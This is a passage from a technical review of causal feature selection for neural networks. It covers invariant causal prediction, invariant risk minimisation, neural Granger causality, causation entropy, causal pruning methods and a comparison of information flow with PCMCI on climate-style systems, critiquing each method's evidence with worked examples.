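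The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so the 94 inputs of the climate networks would give about 2 × 10²⁸ subsets, far too many to test. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) lists the amount of computation and the method's limited power to detect causes in moderately sized samples as main obstacles. Peters and colleagues suggest first shortening the list of inputs, for instance with the lasso, but this is safe only if the lasso keeps all the parents.

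Adding inputs one at a time takes less computation but can miss the correct set. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) describes a simulation with two true parents in which one parent alone scored as slightly less invariant than no inputs (0.1663 versus 0.1617, where lower is better). A search that accepts only improvements therefore never reached the correct pair.

*Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to yes-or-no outcomes, counts and survival times. It uses regression models suited to each kind of target because tests that assume no model often have low power.

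Invariant causal prediction is a poor way to choose inputs for a network because it was designed to avoid false claims about causes. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, point out that if all the domains are identical, it returns no inputs, although using every input would then predict best. They instead choose the subset with the lowest error on validation data among those that pass. In the example above, this rule picks X1. Unlike invariant causal prediction, it doesn't guarantee that the chosen inputs are causes, since an effect of the target can pass if its link to the target happens to be stable in the training domains.

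### The guarantee for the worst case

The main theoretical result in favour of causal inputs concerns the largest error a model can make in any domain. For a linear model with causal coefficients β, which are zero for every input that is not a parent, Bühlmann gives it as

argmin_b max_{e ∈ F} E[(Y^e − X^e b)²] = β.

F is the set of all domains in which the target's mechanism is unchanged, however the inputs change. Among all coefficients b, the causal ones have the smallest worst-case error over F, so statisticians call the result minimax.

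To see why, suppose that an intervention sets the inputs to the values x. The target is then xβ plus noise with variance σ², and a model with coefficients b has the expected squared error

(x(β − b))² + σ².

If b = β, the error is σ² in every such domain. If b differs from β in even one coefficient, some choice of x makes the first term arbitrarily large, so a non-causal model's error has no upper limit.

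The proof requires domains that can be arbitrarily extreme. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same point with a domain in which X2 is always one million. Few hospitals or climates differ that much from the training data, so a model with a bad worst case may still be the better one in every domain where people use it.

The new domain must also belong to F, which nobody can verify from the training data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for any invariant set of inputs, causal or not. They call it a strong assumption that the invariance extends to the new domain, but believe no useful guarantee is possible without something like it.

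*Anchor regression* (2018) offers a compromise by protecting only against shifts up to a chosen size. When the domains are separate groups, it chooses b to minimise

(average squared residual within domains) + γ · (average squared mean residual of each domain),

where the first term measures each residual from its domain's mean. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model more heavily for predicting too high in one domain and too low in another, and protects it against larger shifts in the directions in which the training domains already differ. It would not help in the example with X1 and X2, because every variable there has mean zero in both domains. What differs is the strength of a link, and the penalty does not register that.

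### When the parent alone predicts better

The same example shows how large a change has to be before the causal model predicts better. Suppose a modeller has data only from the domain with a = 1. A model using only the parent predicts Y as X1, and its error, e, has variance 1.

Adding X2 helps because X2 carries information about e. At a = 1, X2 − X1 = e + u. Since e and u are equally variable, the best estimate of e is half of this difference. The two-input model therefore predicts

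X1 + ½(X2 − X1) = ½X1 + ½X2,

and its error is ½(e − u), with variance 0.5. In the training domain, including the effect halves the error.

In a new domain with another value of a, the model keeps its weights of ½ and ½. Substituting X2 = a(X1 + e) + u gives

Y − ½X1 − ½X2 = ½[(1 − a)X1 + (2 − a)e − u].

The three terms are independent with variance 1, so the mean squared error is

((1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1)/4.

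The parent-only model's error stays at 1 because a does not appear in the equation for Y. The two errors are equal when a² − 3a + 1 = 0, which gives a = (3 ± √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62.

| a in the new domain | Both inputs | Parent only |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1 |

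The parent-only model is better only if a falls below about 0.38 or rises above about 2.62, which means the link between the target and its effect X2 must lose more than 60% of its strength or become more than two and a half times as strong. With smaller changes, the non-causal model, which includes X2, remains better even though its coefficients are no longer the best ones. At a = 1.5, it is more accurate than it was in training.

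If a varies from domain to domain around its training value of 1, with variance V, the two-input model's average error is (1 + V)/2. The parent-only model is better on average only if V is greater than 1, which means that the standard deviation of a is larger than its training value. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a similar model trained on several domains. They find that leaving the effect out never increases the average error if the strength of the effect averages zero across domains. Otherwise, leaving it out is guaranteed to reduce the average error only if the strength varies enough.

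All this assumes that the equation for Y stays the same. Suppose instead that a remains 1 but the parent's influence changes, so that Y = kX1 + e. The parent-only model then has an error of (k − 1)² + 1, and the two-input model has an error of ((k − 1)² + 2)/4, which is smaller for every k. At k = 3 the errors are 5 and 1.5. Including the effect X2 reduces the error because X2 still reflects the value of Y when the parent no longer predicts it well. Whether to use only parents therefore depends on which links are likely to change. The case for doing so is strong when the target's own mechanism is a law of physics and its effects depend on local habits, and weak when the reverse is true.

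### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets of the inputs makes sense only if the inputs are meaningful variables. In a photograph, useful quantities such as an animal's shape have to be computed from many pixels, and no single pixel causes the label "cow". Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns the invariant features with a neural network.

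The network consists of Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a final layer w, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM chooses the Φ and w with the lowest total error, on the condition that the same w is the best possible final layer in every training domain. For example, if 80% of the cows photographed in one country stood on grass and 90% in another, a Φ that included the green background would fail the condition, because the best weight for the background would differ between the countries.

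Checking this condition exactly would mean training a separate final layer for every candidate Φ. The practical version fixes w at 1, lets Φ produce the whole prediction, and minimises

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

R^e is the error in domain e. The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce that error. It is zero in every domain if no rescaling helps, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for nonzero derivatives.

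Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRM reached 70.8% in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a network that saw only grey images.

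The test behind those scores reversed the spurious correlation completely, like moving a from 1 to a negative value in the example above. This gives an invariant model its greatest advantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed IRM, later found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as IRM across a range of image datasets.

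#### Too few domains

Theoretical work explains that IRM can fail because its condition concerns only the average of Y for given features, whereas invariant causal prediction also compares the spread around that average. Arjovsky and colleagues chose the looser condition so that a change in the amount of noise in Y would not rule out the true parents, but it also lets more non-causal features pass.

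For example, in the domains with a = 1 and a = 0.5, the best prediction from the effect X2 alone is 0.67 X2 in both, so X2 meets IRM's condition. Its average error over the two domains is (0.67 + 1.33)/2 = 1, the same as that of the parent X1, so IRM's criterion does not favor the parent. In a new domain with a = −1, the model using X2 would have an error of 6 and the model using X1 an error of 1. For almost any other pair of values of a, some mixture of X1 and X2 also meets the condition. A third training domain with a different a would exclude that mixture.

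Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind for classification. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every domain, and d_e others have a relation that varies between domains. If the data are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the right classifier when there are more than d_e training domains. With d_e domains or fewer, its solution relies on the varying features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower training error than the best invariant one. Having enough domains is difficult with photographs, because they have many background features and datasets rarely have more than a handful of domains.

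The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier can almost satisfy IRM's objective and behave like the ideal classifier on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one on inputs far enough from that data. If the new domain reverses the spurious correlations, its accuracy there is close to zero. The penalty cannot prevent this because it depends only on how the network behaves on inputs like those in the training data.

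These proofs show that bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. Two domains were enough in the coloured digits experiment, and Arjovsky and colleagues called their own requirement for the number of domains pessimistic. However, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems modelled on the ones that motivated the method, and can then do worse in new domains than ordinary training. They attribute much of this failure to the difference between the original condition and the penalty that replaces it.

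### Sparse invariant subnetworks

Other researchers have looked for invariance in the network's connections. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, suggest that a network trained on spurious correlations may still contain a smaller network that relies on the stable features. Their method, modular risk minimisation, first trains the full network. It then holds the weights fixed and learns which connections to keep by minimising the training error plus a penalty on the number kept. Finally, it resets the remaining connections to their initial weights and retrains them.

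Their evidence that good subnetworks exist came partly from choosing the connections using data without the spurious correlation. A modeller facing an unknown domain does not have such data. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, later argued that searches for such subnetworks can fail when the spurious correlation in the training data is strong. They concluded that the search needs enough examples that go against the correlation, such as cows on sand.

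Zhou, Lin and colleagues proposed SparseIRM in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022). The method limits the number of connections throughout training while applying the IRM penalty. They argue that a very large network can satisfy the penalty by memorising its training data, and that pruning only after training may remove the invariant features. They reported better accuracy than earlier methods, but mostly on datasets with spurious correlations built in, like the coloured digits.

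Limiting the number of connections does not by itself favour stable features. A network needs very few connections to tell red from green and many more to recognise the shape of a digit, so the smallest accurate subnetwork may be one that uses the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that simple models tend to exploit spurious correlations because these are often easier to detect. In SparseIRM, the invariance penalty therefore has to exclude the colour, and it can do so only if the training domains differ enough in how colour relates to the label.

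## Pruning and arranging connections by causal measures

Unlike SparseIRM, some methods need data from only one domain. They use a causal measure to decide which connections a network should have or how to order its layers.

Removing connections may help a network do better on new examples whichever connections it loses, because a smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training data. To show that a causal measure helps, a researcher has to compare the network with others that have equally many connections, chosen at random or by keeping the largest weights (magnitude pruning). For a network laid out after a causal graph, the equivalent control is a random graph of the same size. This control can matter a great deal. In the fuzzy cognitive map experiment, the best randomly wired map came close to the causal one.

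### Input weights that training sets to zero

Granger's test normally assumes linear relations. Tank, Covert and colleagues (2017), in *An Interpretable and Sparse Neural Network Model for Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery*, removed that assumption by training a separate neural network for each series. The network for series i predicts its next value from the last K values of every series. If all the weights that leave series j are zero, then series j cannot affect the prediction and does not Granger-cause series i. Training minimises

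Σ_t (x_i(t) − g_i(past values))² + λ Σ_j ‖W_j‖.

Here g_i is the network, W_j is the vector of first-layer weights on past values of series j, and ‖W_j‖ is its length. Statisticians call this penalty a group lasso because it removes a whole group of weights.

The penalty produces exact zeros because it depends on the length of W_j rather than its square. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm shortens every W_j by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it is shorter than that amount. If the amount is 0.01, a group of length 0.3 that contributes nothing to the prediction reaches zero after 30 steps. Weight decay, the common penalty on squared weights, would shrink the group by a fixed percentage at each step, so the group would never reach zero.

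Tank and colleagues used separate networks because the outputs of a single network share hidden units, so setting the first-layer weights of series j to zero would remove its influence on every output. They also note that zero weights are sufficient but not necessary for Granger non-causality, since later layers could cancel the influence of a series whose first-layer weights are not zero.

Another difficulty is that the penalty covers only the first layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In these networks, halving the first layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights halves the penalty without changing any prediction. λ therefore has a definite meaning only if something also limits the later weights.

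*Neural Granger Causality* (2018) tested the method on harder problems and added a version with LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from step to step. It scored the links by AUROC, the chance that a true link ranks above an absent one, so guessing gives 50%. On 1,000 steps of the Lorenz-96 system, a simple chaotic model of the atmosphere, ordinary networks scored 99% when the chaos was weak and 92% when it was strong, while LSTMs scored 90% and 96%. *Granger Causality using Neural Networks* (2022) found LSTMs marginally ahead on linear data. In another test it reports, ordinary networks did better, but the gap narrowed with more data.

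The most realistic test used simulated gene activity from the DREAM3 challenge, with five datasets of 100 genes and only 966 time points each. The LSTM version had the highest AUROC on all five, beating methods that included a linear model with a lasso penalty. This advantage over ordinary sparse regression probably comes from allowing nonlinear relations, since both methods select inputs by how much they help prediction. The experiments also measure only how accurately the links were recovered, not whether a network with the selected inputs forecasts better than one with all of them.

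A second version of the penalty helps users who don't know how far back an influence reaches. It penalizes longer lags more heavily, so the network drops them first. When the maximum lag rose from 5 to 20 steps, the plain group lasso fell from 89% to 84% on Lorenz-96 data, while this version stayed at about 94%.

#### The same links without a sparsity penalty

Sultan and Ombao (2025), in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, ran a control relevant to the argument for sparse weights. They trained one network on all the series together, with weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training) but no penalty that forces weights to zero. To test whether series i influences series j, they replaced the past values of series i with zeros and checked whether the error in predicting series j rose. They repeated this with many random dropout patterns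 and measured the strength of the evidence by the share of cases in which the error rose.

On systems of three series with 1,000 time steps, this method recovered the links perfectly when one series drove the other two and when two series drove the third. For a chain, in which the first series drove the second and the second drove the third, the average AUROC was 88%. The influences had the form tanh(|x|), which is symmetric around zero, so Liang's linear estimate would have found no flow from the common cause to either of its effects.

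These systems are small, and the averages cover only three datasets, so the result may not hold for 100 genes. Still, it shows that a network can rely on the right inputs without any zero weights, although sparse weights make the links easier to read off.

### A gradient-based search for the Markov blanket

In the 2025 conference paper *Gradient-based Causal Feature Selection*, Ling, Guo and colleagues train a network to find the target's Markov blanket in data without a time order. The network reconstructs each variable from others through a matrix A, whose entries give the strength of the link between each pair. A lasso penalty keeps A sparse, and a mask restricts it to the target's neighbourhood.

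The links must not form a loop, which is hard to enforce because a link is either present or absent, while gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. Ling and colleagues use a condition from earlier work on causal graphs:

tr(e^(A∘A)) − d = 0.

A∘A is A with every entry squared, d is the number of variables, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The exponential is a weighted sum of powers of the matrix, and the diagonal of the k-th power adds up all the loops of k links. If two variables are linked with strength a in one direction and b in the other, the left-hand side equals 2(cosh(ab) − 1). This is zero only if a or b is zero, and it shrinks smoothly as either approaches zero.

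They compared the method with nine others on artificial data from random graphs. The score was F1, which combines the share of selected variables that are correct with the share of correct variables that are selected. With 50 variables and 1,000 samples, the method scored 0.46 and the best of the others in the published table scored 0.44. With 1,500 variables and 5,000 samples, the scores were 0.59 and 0.33, though the new method took ten minutes and the other took under two seconds. On real measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human cells, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64.

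The advantage in large systems is substantial, but all nine methods used for comparison were also causal selection methods. The comparison did not include an ordinary lasso, although some sparse selection algorithms search approximately for the same Markov blanket. Ling and colleagues also did not test whether the selected inputs improve prediction, in the same domain or a new one.

### Choosing the terms of an equation by causation entropy

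The same problem arises when scientists replace a large simulation with a few short equations, known as a reduced-order model. They list candidate terms for the rate of change of each variable, such as x, y, x² and xy, and then decide which to keep. Causation entropy measures how much uncertainty about the outcome falls when one candidate is added to all the rest:

C_j = H(X′ | all terms except Z_j) − H(X′ | all terms).

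X′ is the next value or the rate of change, Z_j is the candidate term, and H is the entropy that remains once the terms after the bar are known. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Minimum Reduced-Order Models via Causal Inference*, rank every candidate this way before estimating any coefficient. The ranking gives them a series of models, from very simple to more detailed.

If the variables are Gaussian, the formula becomes

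C_j = ½ ln(v_without / v_with),

where the two v's are the variances of the prediction error without and with the term. Causation entropy then depends only on the partial correlation that PC1 also uses. With two series and one lag, it is the same as transfer entropy. With more candidates, transfer entropy conditions only on the target's own past, while causation entropy conditions on every other term as well.

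Causation entropy detects a cause that the Liang–Kleeman estimator missed. In the earlier example X1(n+1) = 0.8 X2(n) + e(n+1), with X2 as white noise, the information flow was zero. The variance of the prediction error is 1.64 without X2 and 1 with it, so the causation entropy is ½ ln 1.64, or about 0.25 nats. Causation entropy can also detect an influence that depends on the square of a variable, if the square is among the candidates.

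Causation entropy can also separate direct from indirect links because it conditions on every other candidate. *Data-Driven Learning of Boolean Networks and Functions by Optimal Causation Entropy Principle* (2020) builds on a proof that a procedure based on causation entropy can recover a network's direct links. It uses the procedure to find the links and logical rules in systems of yes-or-no variables.

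However, a main cause can score low when another candidate is strongly correlated with it. Suppose the outcome is Z1 + e, where both terms have variance 1, and the list also contains Z2, a copy of Z1 with added noise of variance 0.01. Z1 would reduce the entropy by 0.35 nats on its own, but by only 0.005 when Z2 is already in the list. An independent term with a coefficient of just 0.2 would score 0.02, four times as much, and so rank above the main cause.

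One could instead add terms one at a time, starting from an empty list. Z1 would then score 0.347 in the first round and Z2 0.342, so with limited data the choice between the cause and its copy would be nearly random. *Practical Considerations for Use of Causation Entropy in Sparsity Identification* notes that earlier work showed the general approach was feasible but left open key questions about its practical use.

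### Removing weights and removing links

A continuous-depth network, or neural ODE, uses a neural network instead of a list of candidate terms to compute the rate of change of every variable. Pruning it can produce two easily confused kinds of sparsity: weight sparsity, where few weights remain, and feature sparsity, where each output depends on few inputs. In a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, removing 209 of the 220 weights can still leave every input connected to the output through a single hidden unit.

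Aliee, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*, developed PathReg, which penalises whole paths from an input to an output as well as individual weights. The strength of a path is the product of the absolute values of its weights, so it is zero if any weight is zero. An output stops depending on an input when every path between them has zero strength.

They tested the method on gene activity in human immune cells. The networks learned how 529 features change as cells develop, using cells from one batch, and then made predictions for four other batches. The batches differ in how the laboratory data came about, which makes this a modest test of new domains. One comparison method, L0, penalises the number of weights, and another, C-NODE, uses a lasso-type penalty. The table gives the mean squared error:

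| | No pruning | L0 | C-NODE | PathReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training batch | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| New batch 1 | 0.34 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.036 |
| New batch 2 | 1.39 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| New batch 3 | 0.22 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| New batch 4 | 1.56 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Input–output links removed | 0% | 80% | 29% | 88% |

Pruning greatly reduced the errors in the new batches, although the errors of the unpruned networks varied widely between runs. The choice of links to remove made very little difference. C-NODE kept 71% of the links and PathReg 12%, yet their errors were almost the same. The improvement therefore seems to come from penalising the weights at all rather than from finding the true links.

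Aliee and colleagues also checked whether PathReg removes spurious links, which they defined as those without support in a reference network of gene regulation. It removed 89% of the spurious links and 88% of all links, so random pruning to the same level would have removed almost as many spurious ones. If most of the possible links are spurious, the two percentages could not differ much, and the test would be a poor measure of how selective the method is.

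The evidence on recovering the dynamics is better. In a small artificial system with known equations, only PathReg and C-NODE learned the true links. Aliee and colleagues conclude that weight sparsity helps a network generalise from noisy or irregular data but doesn't stop it from learning spurious dependencies, which would make the network unreliable for predicting the effect of an intervention.

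Pruning without any causal estimate also helps continuous-depth networks. *Sparse Flows* (2021) found that removing a certain share of the connections improved generalisation when these networks learned the distribution of a dataset. It attributes the improvement to a flatter minimum, where small changes to the remaining weights affect the error less. Better generalisation after pruning is therefore not evidence that the remaining connections are causal.

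### Scores for causes of the network's own behaviour

Some methods score the connections or units of an already trained network by their causal effect on its output or accuracy. Such a score contains no information about what causes the target in the world. For example, a score based on the output would have favoured the upper-air moisture in Brenowitz and Bretherton's network.

#### Random noise as an intervention

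In *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning*, Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues (2021) intervene on a network by replacing its input with 5,000 samples of Gaussian noise, and they record the output of every unit. They estimate the mutual information between each unit and each unit in the previous layer. Mutual information measures how much knowing one unit's output reduces uncertainty about the other's. They score each unit by the sum of these values and prune the lowest-scoring units first.

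Because the noise is the only source of variation, it must have caused any information that reaches a unit, but this doesn't show which connection the information came through. Suppose the input drives units a and b identically, and a third unit, c, receives a signal only from b. The input then confounds a and c, which share as much information as b and c do, although a does not influence c.

The problem can affect every layer after the first hidden layer, which escapes it because the noise in each input is independent of the rest. Earlier work that inspired the method avoided the problem by applying noise separately to each layer. Ferianc and colleagues found that their method got worse as networks got deeper, and they too blame the assumption that a unit's inputs are independent.

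Their experiment has the right controls, since it compares their score with magnitude pruning, random pruning and three other methods at every pruning rate. They trained 12 small networks on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, and 12 on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The networks had one to three hidden layers with 16 to 256 units each. Pruning by their score raised error somewhat less than the other methods did, mainly at low pruning rates, and they call the improvement marginal. On the MNIST and FashionMNIST image datasets, their method did worse than the alternatives. They suggest this is because those images, which are mostly black, are too unlike Gaussian noise.

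The method needs no training data, which is useful when the data are private. But because its score uses neither real inputs nor correct answers, it cannot distinguish a stable relation from a spurious correlation that holds only in the training domain.

#### Weights that Granger-cause accuracy

Sahu, Chadda and colleagues (2023), in *To Prune or not to Prune*, looked for causes in the training process. They recorded every weight during training, then trained the network again with one starting weight slightly changed. They used the difference between the two runs to compute, for successive windows of 200 steps, each weight's Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearly identical starting points drift apart. They then used a Granger test to check whether each weight's series of exponents helped to predict the network's accuracy.

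It is unclear which weights they removed. In their overview, they describe pruning the weights that do not Granger-cause accuracy, but in their account of the experiments, they describe pruning those that do Granger-cause misclassification. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the method removed 139 of 41,000 weights. The first description implies that all the other 40,861 weights Granger-caused accuracy, while the second implies that only the 139 Granger-caused misclassification.

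The test is also weak. The weights change and accuracy usually rises during training, so training progress is a common cause of both series. Testing one weight at a time does not remove the influence of training progress.

Sahu and colleagues tried two versions of the method on seven small datasets, one of which was a reduced form of another. One version used the whole training run and the other only its first part. Magnitude pruning was more accurate than both on two datasets:

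| Dataset | Full-run version | Early version | Magnitude | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 86.9% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Banknote | 89.1% | 89.5% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Titanic | 71.8% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Vowel | 75.4% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| MNIST | 91.7% | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

On the two remaining datasets, both drawn from the Iris flower data, the methods scored either 90% or 93%, a difference of one flower in a test set of 30. Sahu and colleagues do not state whether magnitude and random pruning removed as many weights as their own method, so the comparison cannot be treated as an equal-sparsity control. Even if it could, the differences are too small and inconsistent to favour the causal score.

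### Hidden units that stand for real variables

The word "cause" can keep its ordinary meaning inside a network if the designer makes the units correspond to things in the world. Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, designed such a network for cancer cells. The inputs are changes in a tumour's DNA, the outputs are changes in gene activity, and the hidden units represent the unmeasured signalling proteins that carry the effect from one to the other.

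A DNA change can affect any protein along the way, so every input connects directly to every hidden layer, not just the first. A lasso penalty removes most of the weights, and Young and colleagues interpret the rest as causal links. They found the lasso far better for this purpose than a penalty on squared weights. Sultan and Ombao did not need sparse weights because they tested each input by removing it. Young and colleagues also want to know how the hidden variables relate to each other, which requires examining the weights.

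They tested the method on artificial data because no complete map of these signalling pathways exists. Most of their datasets came from a known graph with 16 inputs, 16 outputs and two hidden layers, and they report that the network could recover the graph's structure. The task is easier than most in one important way: we already know from biology that the inputs cause the outputs, so the network only has to find the route between them.

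### Layers in the order of a causal graph

When the causal direction is unknown, a designer can estimate a causal graph and use it to shape the network. CASTLE (Kyono, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2020) does both at once. The network learns to predict the target while also learning to reconstruct each input from the other variables, under the no-loops condition described above. This extra task shrinks the weights of inputs that are not causes in the estimated graph. CASTLE+, a later version by Russo and Toni, lets experts supply the graph.

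Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, use the graph more directly in their causality-informed neural network (CINN). They leave out variables with no links and sort the rest by their position in the graph. Variables without causes become the network's inputs, variables with both causes and effects go in the middle layers, and variables without effects go in the last layer. The network learns to predict all the middle and last variables together, including the actual target.

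They compared CINN with CASTLE, CASTLE+ and seven ordinary training methods on five public datasets. CASTLE+ used the same graph as CINN. The table shows the mean squared error on test data:

| Dataset | Rows | Best ordinary method | CASTLE | CASTLE+ | CINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.081 |
| Wine quality | 4,898 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.703 |
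| Facebook posts | 500 | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.079 |
| Chemical build-up in organisms | 779 | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.280 |
| Violent crime | 1,994 | 0.383 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.318 |

CASTLE was never more than 0.003 better than the best ordinary method, a difference far smaller than the variation between test runs. CINN's improvements were much larger on three of the five datasets.

These improvements are hard to credit to causal knowledge. The test rows came from random splits of the same datasets, so the domain did not change. Leaving out the target's effects can then help only by making the network less likely to memorise its training data, which is a danger with 500 rows. Many other restrictions could do the same. Learning to predict several variables at once may also help, whether or not the graph is right.

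A comparison with a random graph would separate these explanations. One could shuffle all the variables except the target, keep the number in each layer the same, and train the network again. The main experiments don't include this control.

CINN's layout also uses only part of the information in the graph. Its variables connect through shared hidden layers rather than through one connection per arrow. An arrow therefore matters only if it changes a variable's layer, and two quite different graphs can produce the same network.

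#### What the experts' corrections changed

Zhang and colleagues edited the graphs that the algorithm found, removing some links and adding others according to which made sense. With the uncorrected graph, CINN's error on the Boston data was 0.187, much worse than the 0.117 of a plain network with early stopping. After they removed three links and added one, the error fell to 0.091, about the same as CASTLE+. Rules about the direction of certain effects, for example that prices fall as crime rises, reduced the error to about 0.08.

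They take this as evidence of the value of correct causal knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that the corrections gave the network three more measured inputs. CINN receives measured values only for variables without causes in the graph and has to predict the rest. In the uncorrected graph, the number of rooms was a cause of the share of residents with lower social status, so the network had to estimate that share from other variables, even though the dataset contains it. Removing the link turned the share into an input. Another correction removed the links into a variable for access to main roads, which also became an input. The added link brought in the crime rate, which the network had not used before.

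In a chain of three variables, ignoring a measured value can double a model's error. Let X2 = X1 + u and Y = X2 + e, where u and e are independent with variance 1. A model that uses the measured value of X2, the direct cause of Y, has a mean squared error of 1. CINN would use only X1 as an input, because X2 has a cause of its own, and the mean squared error could then not fall below 2. Even when the causal graph is correct, this design can discard the measured values of the target's direct causes, which are the inputs with the strongest support in causal theory.

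The discovered graphs were unreliable. In the graph for the wine data, a wine's quality score was a cause of its sulphur dioxide content. This left quality, the target, without any causes, so CINN could not predict it until Zhang and colleagues reversed a link. The no-loops condition alone does not prevent such errors. If two standardised variables have a linear relation with correlation ρ, predicting either one from the other gives the same error, 1 − ρ², so the fit gives no reason to prefer either direction.

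Zhang and colleagues made extensive corrections to the graphs for the larger datasets. They removed 22 links and added 7 for the Facebook data, and removed 42 and added 14 for the crime data. CINN's results on these datasets therefore come from networks built on graphs that people had revised by hand. A network built on the algorithm's graph alone might do much worse, as it did on the Boston data.

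## Whether the methods find the true causes

Every benefit claimed for causal selection depends on the selected inputs causing the target. Researchers can test this premise on simulated systems, where the equations give the true links, and on a few real ones, such as rivers, where water flows only downstream.

### Information flow and PCMCI on the same data

Docquier, Di Capua and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison of Liang–Kleeman information flow and PCMCI in *A comparison of two causal methods in the context of climate analyses*. David Docquier, who computed the information flows, and Stéphane Vannitsem had already published climate studies with that method, including one by Vannitsem and Liang. Carlos Pires had led work on a nonlinear version. Giorgia Di Capua, who ran PCMCI, and Reik Donner had used it before, in one case with Runge, who developed it. Liang commented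 on the analysis, and two of the four artificial systems came from his papers.

They used the linear version of both methods and simulated three of the systems for about a million steps each. The table leaves out the influence of a variable on itself:

| System | True links | Correlation | Information flow | PCMCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables | 1 of 2 possible | 1 found, 1 invented | 1 found, 0 invented | 0 found, 0 invented |
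| Six variables | 7 of 30 | 7 found, 23 invented | 7 found, 0 invented | 7 found, 0 invented |
| Nine variables, without lags | 9 of 72 | 9 found, 25 invented | 8 found, 13 invented | Not run |
| Nine variables, with lags | 9 of 72 | 9 found, 46 invented | 9 found, 5 invented | 9 found, 4 invented |

Both methods were much better than correlation at leaving out false links. In the six-variable system, the strongest correlation (0.37) was between two variables that share a cause but do not affect each other.

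In the two-variable system, x2 drives x1, but PCMCI missed the link because its second stage conditions on the past of the source as well as the target. This conditioning protects against false links between slowly changing series, but it can also hide true ones. The simulation moves in steps of 0.001 time units, so x2 hardly changes from one step to the next. Conditioning on its previous value leaves only the latest random push, whose partial correlation with x1 is about 0.0005. Chance alone produces values of around 0.001 in a series this long. When Docquier and colleagues kept only every hundredth step, the partial correlation rose to about 0.05 and the chance level to 0.01, and PCMCI found the link. Information flow instead uses the whole value of x2, which varies about 22 times as much as a single push.

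In the nine-variable system, some causes take up to four steps to act. Without lags, the information flow estimator covers only one step, so it gave a flow above 1% only to the four links with that delay. Adding earlier values of every series as extra variables, 36 in all, let it find all nine links. PCMCI includes lags by design.

Docquier and colleagues conclude that information flow does better with few variables and PCMCI with many, but their evidence is thin. PCMCI missed one more link than information flow in the smallest system, information flow reported one more false link than PCMCI in the largest, and the methods tied in between. The systems also differ in more than size, since the smallest changes almost continuously and the largest changes in discrete steps with long delays. These differences explain the results at least as well as the number of variables does.

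Information flow also indicated that all six variables in the middle system influence themselves, but only two do. An anonymous referee of *A comparison of two causal methods in the context of climate analyses* asked for an explanation and suggested advising against this use of the method. The estimator predicts the change x(n+1) − x(n), so it counts the −x(n) term as a self-influence even if x(n+1) does not depend on x(n). This affects the normalised flows but doesn't create false links between variables.

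#### The chaotic system

The fourth system was the Lorenz model of 1963, a much simplified description of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = 28x − y − xz, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

Docquier and colleagues did not score the methods here, but the results can be checked against the equations, which contain five links between different variables: x and y drive each other, y and z drive each other, and x drives z. Information flow found only the two links between x and y. PCMCI also found the two between y and z, with strengths close to zero, but missed the link from x to z.

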